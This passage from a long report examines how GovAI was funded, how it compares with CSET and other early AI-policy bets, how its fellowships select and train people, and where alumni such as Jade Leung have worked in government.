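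The early figures have a similar gap. GovAI was part of FHI until 2021 and presumably benefited from FHI's own funding, but the amounts above include only grants for Dafoe, GovAI or named collaborators. The early group therefore cost at least that much.

### How the funders set the amounts

Open Philanthropy named a single investigator for some of its grants, such as Nick Beckstead for the Oxford gift. For its $450,000 grant to GovAI in 2020, it named a panel, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, but that the committee's "aggregated judgments" determined the grant size. It did not explain how it combined those judgments, or why visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher justified that amount, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

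The size of a grant can depend heavily on how a committee combines its members' opinions. Suppose five of six members would give a group nothing and the sixth would give it $600,000. Taking the average produces a grant of $100,000, while taking the median produces no grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund used a more elaborate system, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), to give more weight to enthusiasm. Several recommenders estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation. For example, a recommender with $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000 might value the first two steps for GovAI at 9 and 5 points, and the first two for another group at 7 and 6. She would give $100,000 to GovAI and $200,000 to the other group, even though GovAI was her first choice. The donor then rates the value of giving each recommender successive amounts to allocate. Software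 simulates the results, and the donor can adjust them before deciding.

This system generally favours a group that one recommender is excited about over one that all of them mildly like. In the first round of 2021, however, any recommender could veto the official endorsement of a grant, though donors could still give the money.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the round recommended $756,000 for GovAI. None of this came from the six recommenders in the main track, although one of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, was on GovAI's board. Recommenders in a track focused on fairness contributed $318,000, and those in a track on freedom contributed $7,000. The other $431,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's ratings. GovAI seems to have had broad support but few strong champions, and the original process would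 have treated such an applicant less well.

Most of the $756,000 was also conditional. GovAI had already received or been promised $60,000 as an advance grant, and the remaining $696,000 was a pledge to match outside donations at 25 cents to the dollar. To claim it all, GovAI had to raise about $2.8 million from other donors by 30 September 2026. Applicants that accepted matching pledges were rated more favorably, so the figure partly reflects GovAI's willingness to raise money elsewhere. The announcement alone is not enough to count the whole $756,000 as GovAI's income.

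By January 2026 Coefficient Giving was also inviting applications from anyone working on AI governance. An advertisement for the call, *Request for Proposals*, gave a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and mentioned both research and training programmes. In the first half of 2025 the same funder had awarded GovAI more than $6.2 million, well above that range.

### CSET, Cambridge and UCLA

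Open Philanthropy's biggest early bet on AI policy was in Washington. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to create the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Georgetown announced the centre in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. The grant averaged $11 million a year, and GovAI's spending did not reach that level until 2025.

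CSET's purpose was more immediate than GovAI's. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) lists three goals: tracking technology in other countries, writing reports and briefings with practical options for policymakers, and preparing staff, students and others for important posts. The main argument for the grant was that governments would soon make decisions about AI and would need good advice. Reports and briefings were CSET's principal product, whereas Dafoe regarded written work as a minor part of GovAI's value.

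The two groups also differed in whom they hired. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence community's research agency. His founding team included a former senior CIA analyst, a former chief judge of a military appeals court and a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy plans. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about Matheny before it made the grant. It was paying for seniority and trust that Dafoe's younger researchers would need years to acquire. CSET is therefore a useful comparison for the argument that funders have to start early, since a funder with enough money can get some of that seniority and trust by hiring people who already have it.

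Matheny was so important to the decision that Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that the grant might be premature, or that CSET might lead to harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI. Open Philanthropy published these serious doubts even though Georgetown's staff reviewed the grant page before publication, as GovAI's staff did for the 2020 grant.

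Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, particularly for work on AI and security, and $38.92 million over three years that August. The three grants total $101.9 million. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* cites a CSET announcement that also put the center's funding at more than $100 million. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed about 27 times as much to CSET as to Dafoe's work and GovAI combined. CSET was also an early bet, since many people considered its subjects niche when it began, as its director wrote in its *Annual Report 2025*.

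Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is closer to FHI than to GovAI or CSET. Tallinn founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees to study threats that could end civilisation, including AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh led its setup from 2013 to 2015 and then directed major research projects there. Because CSER's academic research programme is broad, it is the least clear case of a bet on future advisers.

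In the first half of 2021 Tallinn recommended $145,000 for CSER, plus $37,000 for its collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Both were for general support, so CSER and its partner could choose whether to spend the money on papers or posts. These sums came years after the centre's founding and are little guide to the size of the original bet. They do show Tallinn's priorities in that round when compared with the $1 million he recommended for a single technical AI research group at Cambridge.

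A less familiar example is the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* (2017) records a grant of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings. Helen Toner, who later joined CSET's founding team and GovAI's board, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. It was about five times what Dafoe's group at Yale received two months later, and more than Open Philanthropy gave for his work and GovAI together before December 2021. Because a funder that backs several groups will be better known for the ones that prosper, a fair judgement of this style of philanthropy would consider what became of the UCLA fellows as well as GovAI's alumni.

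### Money before and after the rise in demand

GovAI said in its *Annual Report 2023* that governments and companies felt pressure to act on AI and were struggling to hire or train experts. The report is a reasonable dividing line between the early bet and later funding, because by then a funder did not need unusual foresight to see that trained people would be useful. The December 2021 grant was Open Philanthropy's last large one before that change.

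The known grants for Dafoe, GovAI and its named collaborators before 2022 come to about $5 million, including the money from Effective Altruism Funds. Nearly two-thirds of that arrived in the second half of 2021. Before then, the group at Yale and Oxford had operated for about four years on roughly $1.9 million in identifiable grants, with help from FHI. Open Philanthropy gave at least $12.8 million between 2022 and mid-2025, which is more than three-quarters of its known funding for Dafoe's work and GovAI.

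GovAI's spending also rose quickly, from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025, an increase of 96%. The 2024 figure alone is more than all the identifiable early grants together. Staff costs, which include pay for fellows, were about 60% of spending in each year, so they rose from roughly $3.6 million to $7.1 million. Some of the extra money paid for training. GovAI had a larger fellowship and ten more full-time staff by the end of 2025. Facilities and equipment costs rose from about $0.6 million to $2.4 million, partly because of one-off work on the new London office, and accounted for nearly a third of the total increase.

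Other academic groups also received larger grants in this later period. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, a newer group at the university GovAI had left. That grant was larger than the known total for GovAI's first five years.

The December 2021 grant spans the two periods. Open Philanthropy made it before the surge in demand, but it lasted two years, and fellows who trained with its support in 2023 entered a very different job market. For judging the funder's foresight, those fellows belong to the early bet. For judging whether GovAI made the difference to someone's career, when that person started looking for work matters more than when the grant was made.

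## How GovAI selects and trains people

GovAI's first recruits learned mostly by working with Dafoe on his research. The fellows trained with the December 2021 grant joined a programme with a timetable.

### From apprenticeship to programme

In the Oxford years, junior researchers trained largely by writing papers with Dafoe. Toby Shevlane, who joined in 2019, worked with him on whether publishing AI research helps people who misuse it more than people who guard against misuse. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe tried to define what makes an asset "strategic" enough to concern the highest levels of a state. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides spend more. Dafoe was an author of at least nine of the 13 main papers and reports that GovAI listed for 2020.

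Newcomers could start from his research agenda or from a reading list that Remco Zwetsloot compiled for people who knew about AI but not international relations, or the reverse. The group relied partly on its host, FHI, to find recruits. In its report for 2018, GovAI said it hoped to bring in more researchers through FHI's Research Scholars Program and new doctoral scholarships. GovAI later gave its own one-year posts a name similar to that program's.

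Beginners get a lot of attention in this kind of arrangement, but it can only take as many people as one professor has time for. In 2019 GovAI started a fellowship for newcomers, received more than 250 applications and took five people that summer. It took seven the following year, about 5% of applicants. The program became the Seasonal Fellowship, which now provides most of GovAI's training.

Those first five fellows joined a core team of seven researchers. By contrast, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) profiles 36 people in the cohort that started in London in January 2026, when the research team numbered about 17. That is more than two fellows per researcher, so GovAI also uses outside supervisors. GovAI says it was able to recruit many more of these supervisors in 2024 because the fellows had become more skilled, which presumably made the fellows easier to supervise.

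### From application to first job

The process takes about as long as the fellowship and its preparation combined. For the London cohort that starts on 18 January 2027, GovAI scheduled work tests for August 2026, interviews for September and decisions for October. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes three rounds:

1. Candidates send a written application. Those who pass take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes.
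2. The best of them do a work test at home, for which GovAI pays them.
3. The remaining candidates have a remote interview, and GovAI checks their references.

GovAI looks for clear and even-handed writing, useful knowledge, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and what it calls "team fit". Team fit includes openness to feedback, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career helping decision-makers handle advanced AI. GovAI does not require a degree, and the subjects it mentions as relevant include economics, computer science, biosecurity, China studies and auditing.

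Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with their supervisor's help. That leaves about ten weeks for the project, which may become a report, a journal article, a newspaper opinion piece or a blog post. Research managers help fellows choose a project and a format. Fellows now choose their own research questions, though in Dafoe's time most of the questions were his.

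During the twelve weeks, fellows work on the project and also attend weekly seminars, skills workshops, question sessions with people who work in the field, and meetings where they criticise one another's drafts. Fellows in London receive £12,000, a desk, weekday lunches and help with travel, and GovAI can sponsor a temporary work visa.

An outside supervisor may work for an organisation that is hiring, or know of one, and GovAI encourages fellows to talk to its staff and contacts about their next job. In GovAI's 2024 survey, alumni said these connections had contributed a lot to their later careers, so it decided to hold more events for former fellows. It has since built a database of their careers, which it plans to use to choose applicants and advise fellows.

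### What fellows work on

According to GovAI, some fellows in the winter 2026 cohort took on subjects that were entirely new to them, while others extended earlier work. Calvin Duff came to GovAI after building neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at a NASA research centre and then working at the British Foreign Office. At GovAI he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs a similar fellowship. Hamish Low, an earlier summer fellow, studied British AI sovereignty (roughly, how far the country can avoid depending on foreign AI) and Britain's strategy for computing power, according to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*.

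Either topic would have suited a university department, where a doctoral student might have had three years for it. In ten weeks, a fellow can read the main sources, interview some people and write a useful paper, but can rarely gather much new data. A fellow who picks the wrong question in week three has little time to find another. That may be why GovAI's selection criteria include judgement about feasibility.

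### Applications and admissions

GovAI's fellowship has grown quickly since 2022, but interest in it has grown much faster.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Approximate admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 250 | 5 | Under 2% |
| 2020 | Not stated | 7 | 5% |
| 2022 | Not stated | 12 | Unknown |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 | 0.41% or 0.45% |

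The two figures for 2025 come from the same report. Garfinkel writes in his introduction that 74 people took part, while the section on training gives 81. GovAI does not explain the difference. The higher number fits the rest of the report better, since GovAI describes it as a 125% increase on the 36 fellows in 2024, and its plan for about 100 in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%.

The rates are also rough because people who start in January apply the year before, so some of the 18,000 applicants in 2025 were competing for places in 2026. Dividing the 100 places planned for 2026 by all 18,000 applicants gives a rate of about 0.56%. On any of these counts, GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 170, compared with about one in 28 in 2023.

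GovAI also reports that applications grew more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024. This implies fewer than about 100 in 2021, well below the 250 who applied for the first fellowship, so the low starting point exaggerates the growth. The 14-fold rise between 2023 and 2024 is still remarkable. It followed the year in which governments and the public began to take AI seriously, and GovAI noticed more mid- and later-career applicants who wanted to move from neighbouring fields.

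Before that, the fellowship was for early-career researchers who wanted to work on the long-term implications of advanced AI, according to *Applications open: GovAI Summer Fellowship 2023*. The calls for 2027 also invite experienced researchers and policy professionals, and GovAI will sometimes adjust the terms for senior people who can't leave a job for three months. GovAI planned a separate visiting fellowship for them in 2025. In late 2026 it was advertising for a manager who might pilot a programme for senior visitors, so progress seems to have been slow.

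### Longer posts and non-research work

Research Scholars stay for a year instead of three months and have more freedom in what they do. They can do policy, social or technical research, advise officials or start their own project, and some are seconded to a ministry or an international body. GovAI had 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and planned for 18 to 20 in 2026. The post suits someone who already knows roughly what they want to work on. It also gives GovAI a year to assess possible staff. John Halstead was a Research Scholar before GovAI offered him a more permanent job, and by early 2026 he led its threat modelling team, which studies how AI might be used to cause serious harm.

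Lennart Heim went through every stage at GovAI. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then joined the research staff. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) calls him "an advertisement for our talent development efforts" and says he became a leading figure in the field within two years. His case is exceptional, but it shows how the programmes can fit together.

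For most of its history GovAI trained researchers, but organisations in the field also need people to run events, manage projects, raise money and talk to journalists and officials. In the summer of 2026 GovAI began testing an Applied Track to train people for this work. Applied fellows get the same pay, seminars and introductions as other London fellows, but they work on a practical task that GovAI or a partner organisation has proposed. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced AI, among the partners for the first summer. Past tasks include organising a series of events, planning a safety organisation's publicity, designing a course for policymakers and automating an organisation's office work.

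A task like this can also be a trial for both sides, because the organisation sees how someone works before deciding whether to hire. The partners now include Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, according to GovAI, so two of GovAI's funders have proposed projects for its fellows. This is useful for fellows who want to work in philanthropy, and it also brings them into closer contact with the funders of their training.

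GovAI's newest position, Entrepreneur-in-Residence, is for people who want to start a company or non-profit. It provides a salary for a year, help from GovAI's staff and $150,000 from partner funders.

### The Washington programmes

The first Washington fellowship started in the autumn of 2025 with 13 people, and a second cohort of 17 followed in the summer of 2026. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) names 16 of the 17. GovAI intends to run two cohorts a year of about 20 people each, which would bring more fellows to Washington each year than the whole fellowship had in 2024.

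The Washington fellowship has much the same timetable and selection process as the London one, but its terms differ. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000, compared with roughly $16,000 at recent exchange rates for a fellow in London. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, for a three-month programme, so GovAI's rate is not unusual. GovAI does not sponsor visas in Washington, so fellows must already be able to work in the United States. Staff in government offices and think tanks may be able to participate part-time. The first call, GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, was for early- and mid-career professionals, and the latest also welcomes promising undergraduates.

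GovAI says it wants fellows with different political backgrounds, though its London calls do not mention this. A political mix is useful in Washington, where an adviser whom one party distrusts may lose all access after an election. It is hard to tell whether GovAI has achieved the mix it wants, because it has not published a breakdown of its cohorts by political outlook.

Supervision may become harder as the Washington programme grows. In November 2026 GovAI had five researchers working on American policy and hoped eventually to have dozens. Until it does, most of a 20-person cohort will probably depend on supervisors from elsewhere.

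GovAI also teaches people who already work in policy and want to stay in their jobs. It piloted an eight-week AI course for current and future American policy staff in early 2023, and ran a longer remote version in 2025, which 16 people completed. In a survey afterwards, 90% of respondents said they would strongly recommend it. The current version, the U.S. AI Policy Program, is for congressional staff, executive branch staff and think-tank researchers. Three cohorts had completed it by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December.

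The course is free and lasts twelve weeks. Each week has three hours of reading and two hours of evening classes, which participants can attend in Washington or online, for a total of about 60 hours. They learn how developers build general-purpose AI, what chips and energy it needs, how it may affect growth and national security, and what regulation Congress and the states have proposed. Past speakers include White House science staff and former employees of leading AI companies. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, offers congressional staff a lighter course. The sample syllabus in its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* has six two-hour evening sessions.

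Sixty hours may be enough for a Senate aide to learn which expert to call and to notice when a lobbyist's claim is doubtful, though it won't make the aide an expert on AI. If the early funders were right that demand for advice comes suddenly, teaching people already in government has an advantage over training outsiders, who must first find a position there.

### Who gets through such strict selection

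GovAI accepts so few applicants that it inevitably turns away many who would have done well. If, for illustration, 5% of the 18,000 applicants in 2025 would have made excellent fellows, there were 900 such people for 81 places, and even a perfect selection process would have rejected more than nine in ten of them.

Rare talent is hard to identify with a short test. Suppose every applicant took one that passed 90% of the excellent candidates and only 10% of the rest. It would pass 810 of the 900 excellent candidates and 1,710 of the 17,100 others, so fewer than a third of those who passed would be excellent. GovAI reads the written applications first, which should raise that share, and a paid work test is a much better guide to research ability than a puzzle. But work tests take time to mark, so GovAI has to eliminate most applicants by quicker methods.

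Those methods probably favour people who reason abstractly, write concisely and are willing to admit uncertainty. These are good qualities in a researcher, but they are less obviously the main ones needed to get a reluctant minister to act or to hold a coalition together. GovAI created the Applied Track for people with other strengths, yet it uses the same reasoning test, which may exclude a gifted fundraiser who is bad at puzzles before the interview.

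The requirement to be serious about a career in this area could also narrow the range of opinion, because someone who thinks the dangers of AI are overblown is less likely to plan a career around them, or to apply. Still, it is reasonable for GovAI not to want to train people who will leave at once. The wording has also become broader since 2023, when the call emphasised long-term implications. An economist who cares only about jobs, or a former officer who cares about military procurement, could now apply without claiming any other concern.

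GovAI is also asking people to recommend candidates, and it may expand this. Recommendations can reach a capable civil servant who would never have looked at GovAI's website, but they can just as easily bring in more friends of existing fellows. The result depends largely on whom GovAI asks and whether recommended candidates still have to pass the same tests as everyone else.

### Teaching expertise or certifying it

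A GovAI fellowship gives later employers evidence of a person's ability, because GovAI has already compared the fellow with thousands of other applicants, marked a work test, conducted an interview and checked references. This evidence would be useful even if the fellow learned nothing during the three-month programme. A small think tank that received 500 applications for one post could hardly screen applicants as thoroughly itself.

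The fellowship does more than certify people, which GovAI could do for much less money by publishing a list of its finalists. Fellows finish a piece of work that employers can read, and they have a supervisor who can describe how they responded to criticism. Newcomers also get an overview of the field. Dafoe thought in 2018 that several months might be enough to get up to speed in AI governance, and three months of full-time work with good advice is at the lower end of that.

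How much the fellowship teaches and how much it certifies probably depends on the fellow. A recent graduate may learn a lot about AI policy but will still lack the experience that makes officials listen. A mid-career specialist in biosecurity already has that experience and mainly needs to learn how AI changes the problem. The specialist can become useful much faster, having done most of the training elsewhere. As GovAI admits more people like this, it is moving somewhat closer to CSET's approach of hiring people with established reputations, although other organisations still employ most of them.

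GovAI has been fairly open about the value of credentials. It said the 2023 pilot of its policy course was meant to give participants "legible expertise", meaning knowledge that other people can recognise. Participants in the current course may put it on their CVs only if they attend at least nine of the twelve sessions, write a short policy memo or opinion piece, and pass an oral exam. This makes the credential more informative than a certificate of attendance. The Seasonal Fellowship has no comparable final exam, so its value as a credential depends more on how hard it is to get in.

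Heim needed a second, longer stage at GovAI before he joined its research staff, and Duff and Low went from GovAI to another fellowship at IAPS. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and two of them appear here only because IAPS lists its fellows. Still, their careers suggest that three months is often an introduction, and that people then need a longer post to develop expertise. GovAI had only 15 Research Scholars in 2025, so most of its 81 fellows that year either arrived with expertise or would have to develop it at a later employer.

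## Alumni in government safety institutes and ministries

Many of GovAI's fellows hope to work in government, but governments had very few posts for AI specialists until 2023. In June of that year the investor Ian Hogarth joined the British government to lead what became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). He recalls in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that its ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had one AI researcher when he arrived. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

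### Why the British government was suddenly hiring

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 surprised ministers. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper gives several reasons why the government needed its own experts. AI companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests bear on national security and require secret knowledge that only governments have. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well.

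AISI's first tasks were to test advanced models, do research on AI safety, and help governments, companies and academics share information. It was not a regulator and did not decide whether a company could release a model. In April 2024 its researchers tested publicly available models to see whether they had dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, how strong their safeguards were, and how well they could act on their own. This is mainly work for engineers and scientists, and a fellow who had spent three months studying licensing rules could have contributed little to it.

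GovAI's people were better suited to other parts of the job, such as deciding which dangers were worth testing for, persuading companies to give access to unreleased models, and explaining the results to ministers. The government was also preparing the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries signed a joint declaration. GovAI's researchers wrote memos for British officials that year, and some joined the department for a time.

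The demand the early funders expected had come, but the first institution Britain built was largely a testing laboratory, and GovAI had mostly trained people to study and advise on policy.

The one researcher Hogarth found in the department was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the science secretary on AI policy. Hogarth's count leaves out any civil servants who handled AI regulation without a research background. Rajkumar later co-wrote papers on AI agents with GovAI's staff, which does not by itself make him an alumnus. By November 2025 he was working on international policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to GovAI.

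### Jade Leung's path into government

Jade Leung is the most prominent GovAI alumnus in government. She helped found and lead GovAI as Head of Research and Partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. BusinessCloud reports that she became OpenAI's governance lead in June 2022.

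Leung joined the British government in October 2023, a month before AISI formally began. BusinessCloud reports that she started as AISI's Chief Technology Officer, but AISI didn't announce that appointment until May 2024. AISI's date is more reliable, and it means she worked in government for about seven months before getting the title.

Leung's title is slightly misleading. Her doctorate was about who controls emerging technologies, whereas AISI's three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, were scientists. AISI described all four as its research leadership. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with helping to build the institute's technical research capability and programme of work, which sounds more like choosing and organising research than carrying out experiments.

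In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, replacing the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. According to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, she would report directly to Starmer and to the science secretary. Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) that she divided her time between Downing Street and AISI.

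Leung has since left both jobs. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from them at the end of the month, for personal reasons, and become Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, which the government launched in July 2026 to put AI at "the very centre of government", in the words of the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Leung also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. GovAI's website still lists her previous posts, so readers who rely on it will overestimate her current access to the Prime Minister.

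Leung held the adviser's post for about 13 months, but she has worked in government for longer, starting under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and continuing under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. The early funders hoped that expertise would stay useful when policies changed, and in her case it did. But her career is a poor guide to what a typical fellow can expect, because she helped run GovAI when it had fewer than ten people and had worked for two years at a leading AI company before the government hired her.

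### Ben Clifford and the international safety report

Ben Clifford, not to be confused with the former adviser of the same surname, did a very different kind of work. The countries at Bletchley agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired it. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations sent representatives, and AISI provided the secretariat, which organised the work. The review would summarise research without recommending policies. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit.

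According to GovAI, Clifford, one of its Research Scholars, was the report's project manager. He also worked with the British government on the summit and on AISI. He had a philosophy degree and had previously founded a startup, run sales teams and managed products. A project manager on such a report has to get drafts from busy scientists, deal with comments from thirty governments and meet the deadline of the next summit. Understanding the subject helps, but the job is not research. GovAI's Applied Track, which began two years later, trains people for this kind of work.

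At least two other people from GovAI have worked on the report or its later editions. The ERA Fellowship, another programme that trains people to reduce AI risks, says on its *Alumni outcomes* page that Claire Dennis "led" the report while she was a Research Scholar. Bengio chaired the first edition and Clifford managed it, so she probably led part of the work or helped to organise a later edition. Dennis now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Stephen Clare, who joined GovAI as a research manager in 2024, is now lead writer of the next edition, according to GovAI.

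GovAI's presence is therefore easier to document in this report than in any ministry. Dennis's career also shows why one can't simply add up different programmes' alumni lists. Both ERA and GovAI can count her, and she had been an American diplomat and a United Nations consultant before she came to GovAI.

### How a secondment works

A secondee works temporarily for another organisation while remaining employed by their own. Secondment suits a ministry that needs help sooner than it can fill a permanent post. Usually the ministry and the employer first agree on the tasks, the length of the posting, the days worked each week and who will pay the salary. The ministry then runs security checks and asks about conflicts of interest. During the posting, the secondee takes instructions from a civil servant and follows the ministry's confidentiality rules. Afterwards, the secondee returns to their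 employer and may later apply for a permanent government job.

Markus Anderljung worked in government before the demand for AI experts took off. In 2022 GovAI seconded him to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, as a Senior Policy Specialist. GovAI gives only the year and the title, so it is unclear what he worked on there. He then returned to GovAI and was leading its policy team by the time the government was building AISI. He had seen from the inside how officials use advice, which must have helped when they began asking GovAI for it.

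In 2023 GovAI sent people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GovAI said it was supplying "implementation capacity", meaning help with carrying out plans as well as advice on them. In 2024 it also had people in AISI, and two more at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, supporting the unit that helps the organisation think about long-term change, the Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI again reported two people at the OECD in 2025, possibly the same two.

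These postings, some full-time and some part-time, were mostly for Research Scholars who wanted direct experience of policy. Scholars spend only a year at GovAI, so six months of full-time work in a ministry would take half their time there. Working two days a week would leave time for research, but they would miss what happened at the ministry on the other three days. GovAI says it seconded more people in 2024 than in 2023, and more again in 2025. It doesn't give totals, but the number cannot have been large, since there were only 15 Research Scholars in 2025.

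A secondment is weaker evidence that a government valued someone's expertise than a job is, because a ministry might accept a secondee from GovAI whom it would not have hired in open competition. If the department reimbursed the salary, it thought the person was worth the money, but if GovAI paid, the department risked very little. GovAI does not explain in its annual reports who paid. This also matters for objections to private funding of people who work in government.

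People have also moved from government to GovAI. According to GovAI, Research Scholar John Lidiard had been a senior policy adviser in the British government and had supported AISI's tests of how people might misuse AI. Oliver Ritchie had advised Treasury ministers on subjects from tax reform to the pandemic, and Leonie Koessler had worked for the German government. Jonas Schuett, who has used the surname Freund since 2025 and leads GovAI's work on risk management, had advised the British government on AI regulation.

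GovAI's recruits thus already had some of the government contacts that GovAI now has. If one of these people later returned to a ministry, GovAI could claim to have taught an official about AI, but not to have started that person's government career. That may still be a good use of its money, because someone who already knows how to get a paper to a minister only needs to learn about AI.

### The posts on public record

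GovAI generally names the institutions its alumni have joined, but not the alumni themselves. The table includes work people did while still at GovAI, such as secondments.

| Name | Role at GovAI | Government or international post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Co-founder, Head of Research and Partnerships | AISI, then its Chief Technology Officer | Joined October 2023, CTO from May 2024 to September 2026 | AI Security Institute, Cabinet Office |
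| Jade Leung | As above | Prime Minister's AI adviser | August 2025 to September 2026 | Markson, Cabinet Office |
| Jade Leung | As above | Vice-Chair of AISI, Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce | Announced September 2026 | Cabinet Office |
| Ben Clifford | Research Scholar | Project manager, first international AI safety report | Report published May 2024 | GovAI |
| Claire Dennis | Research Scholar | Work on the international report | While at GovAI | ERA Fellowship |
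| Stephen Clare | Research manager | Lead writer, next edition of the international report | Current in 2026 | GovAI |
| Markus Anderljung | Staff | Senior Policy Specialist, Cabinet Office (secondment) | 2022 | GovAI |
| Not named | Seasonal Fellows | AISI | By early 2024 | GovAI |
| Not named | Seasonal Fellows | UK science department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | 2024 | GovAI |
| Not named | Research Scholars | EU AI Office | 2024 | GovAI |
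| Not named | Seasonal Fellows | AISI | 2025 | GovAI |
| Not named | Research Scholars | AISI | 2025 | GovAI |
| Not named | Programme alumni | US Senate | 2025 | GovAI |

The unnamed entries may represent very few people. GovAI mentions three government bodies that 2024 fellows had joined, which could mean as few as three of that year's 36 fellows. It introduces the list as examples of where "many" graduates had gone, but the list also includes think tanks and companies. Since GovAI gives only examples, there may also be officials it has not mentioned.

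The posts differ in power as well as seniority. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps enforce the EU's AI law, so a fairly junior official there may work on rules that companies have to follow. AISI had no such authority when it began and depended on companies to cooperate. An adviser to the Prime Minister has no formal power over companies either, but can bring a problem to someone who does.

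### Policy, strategy and technical jobs at AISI

AISI recruited most of its technical staff from AI companies and universities. Among its research directors in May 2024, Irving had come from Google DeepMind, while Summerfield and Gal were Oxford academics. GovAI was much too small to staff the institute. It reports that it took 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Even the 2023 group was smaller than AISI's technical team in May 2024, and most of GovAI's fellows were training for a different kind of work.

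People also reached AISI's other jobs by routes other than GovAI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Antony Declercq* describes AISI's Head of Institutional Strategy, who leads the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security. GovAI's researchers study very similar questions, but Declercq came from the culture department, where he had worked on measuring the results of digital regulation. AISI's directors are now Henry de Zoete, who previously advised a prime minister on AI, and Nate Burnikell, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows.

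Other training programmes also supplied people. ERA lists Alexander Davies at AISI and Gabriel Mukobi at the US AI Safety Institute. Mukobi co-wrote a 2024 paper with GovAI researchers on how society can adapt to advanced AI. He could easily be counted among "GovAI people" on a broad definition, but on a stricter one his career would be credited to ERA or to no programme at all.

GovAI alumni whose work in the British government is on record mostly did policy work or managed projects, and Leung helped direct an organisation of scientists. GovAI has not said what its alumni at AISI do. Some may be technical researchers, since GovAI has admitted people with backgrounds in computer science and engineering. But nothing on record suggests that GovAI was an important source of the people who test models.

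These alumni may have been important despite being few. Two or three people in a laboratory usually decide what the other 30 will test, and a good project manager can determine whether a report appears before or after a summit. Leung could make such decisions at AISI from at least May 2024. Most other GovAI alumni in government probably could not, and an unnamed graduate in a ministry might be anything from a trusted adviser to a junior analyst on a short contract.

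### GovAI and CSET in Washington

GovAI has had a much smaller presence in the American government. It says it spent comparatively little time on American policymakers in 2024. It dealt mainly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards. At least one fellowship graduate joined the department that year, but GovAI does not say which part. The alumni who went to the Senate may have advised a senator for a few months or drafted bills for a committee, and these jobs differ greatly in influence.

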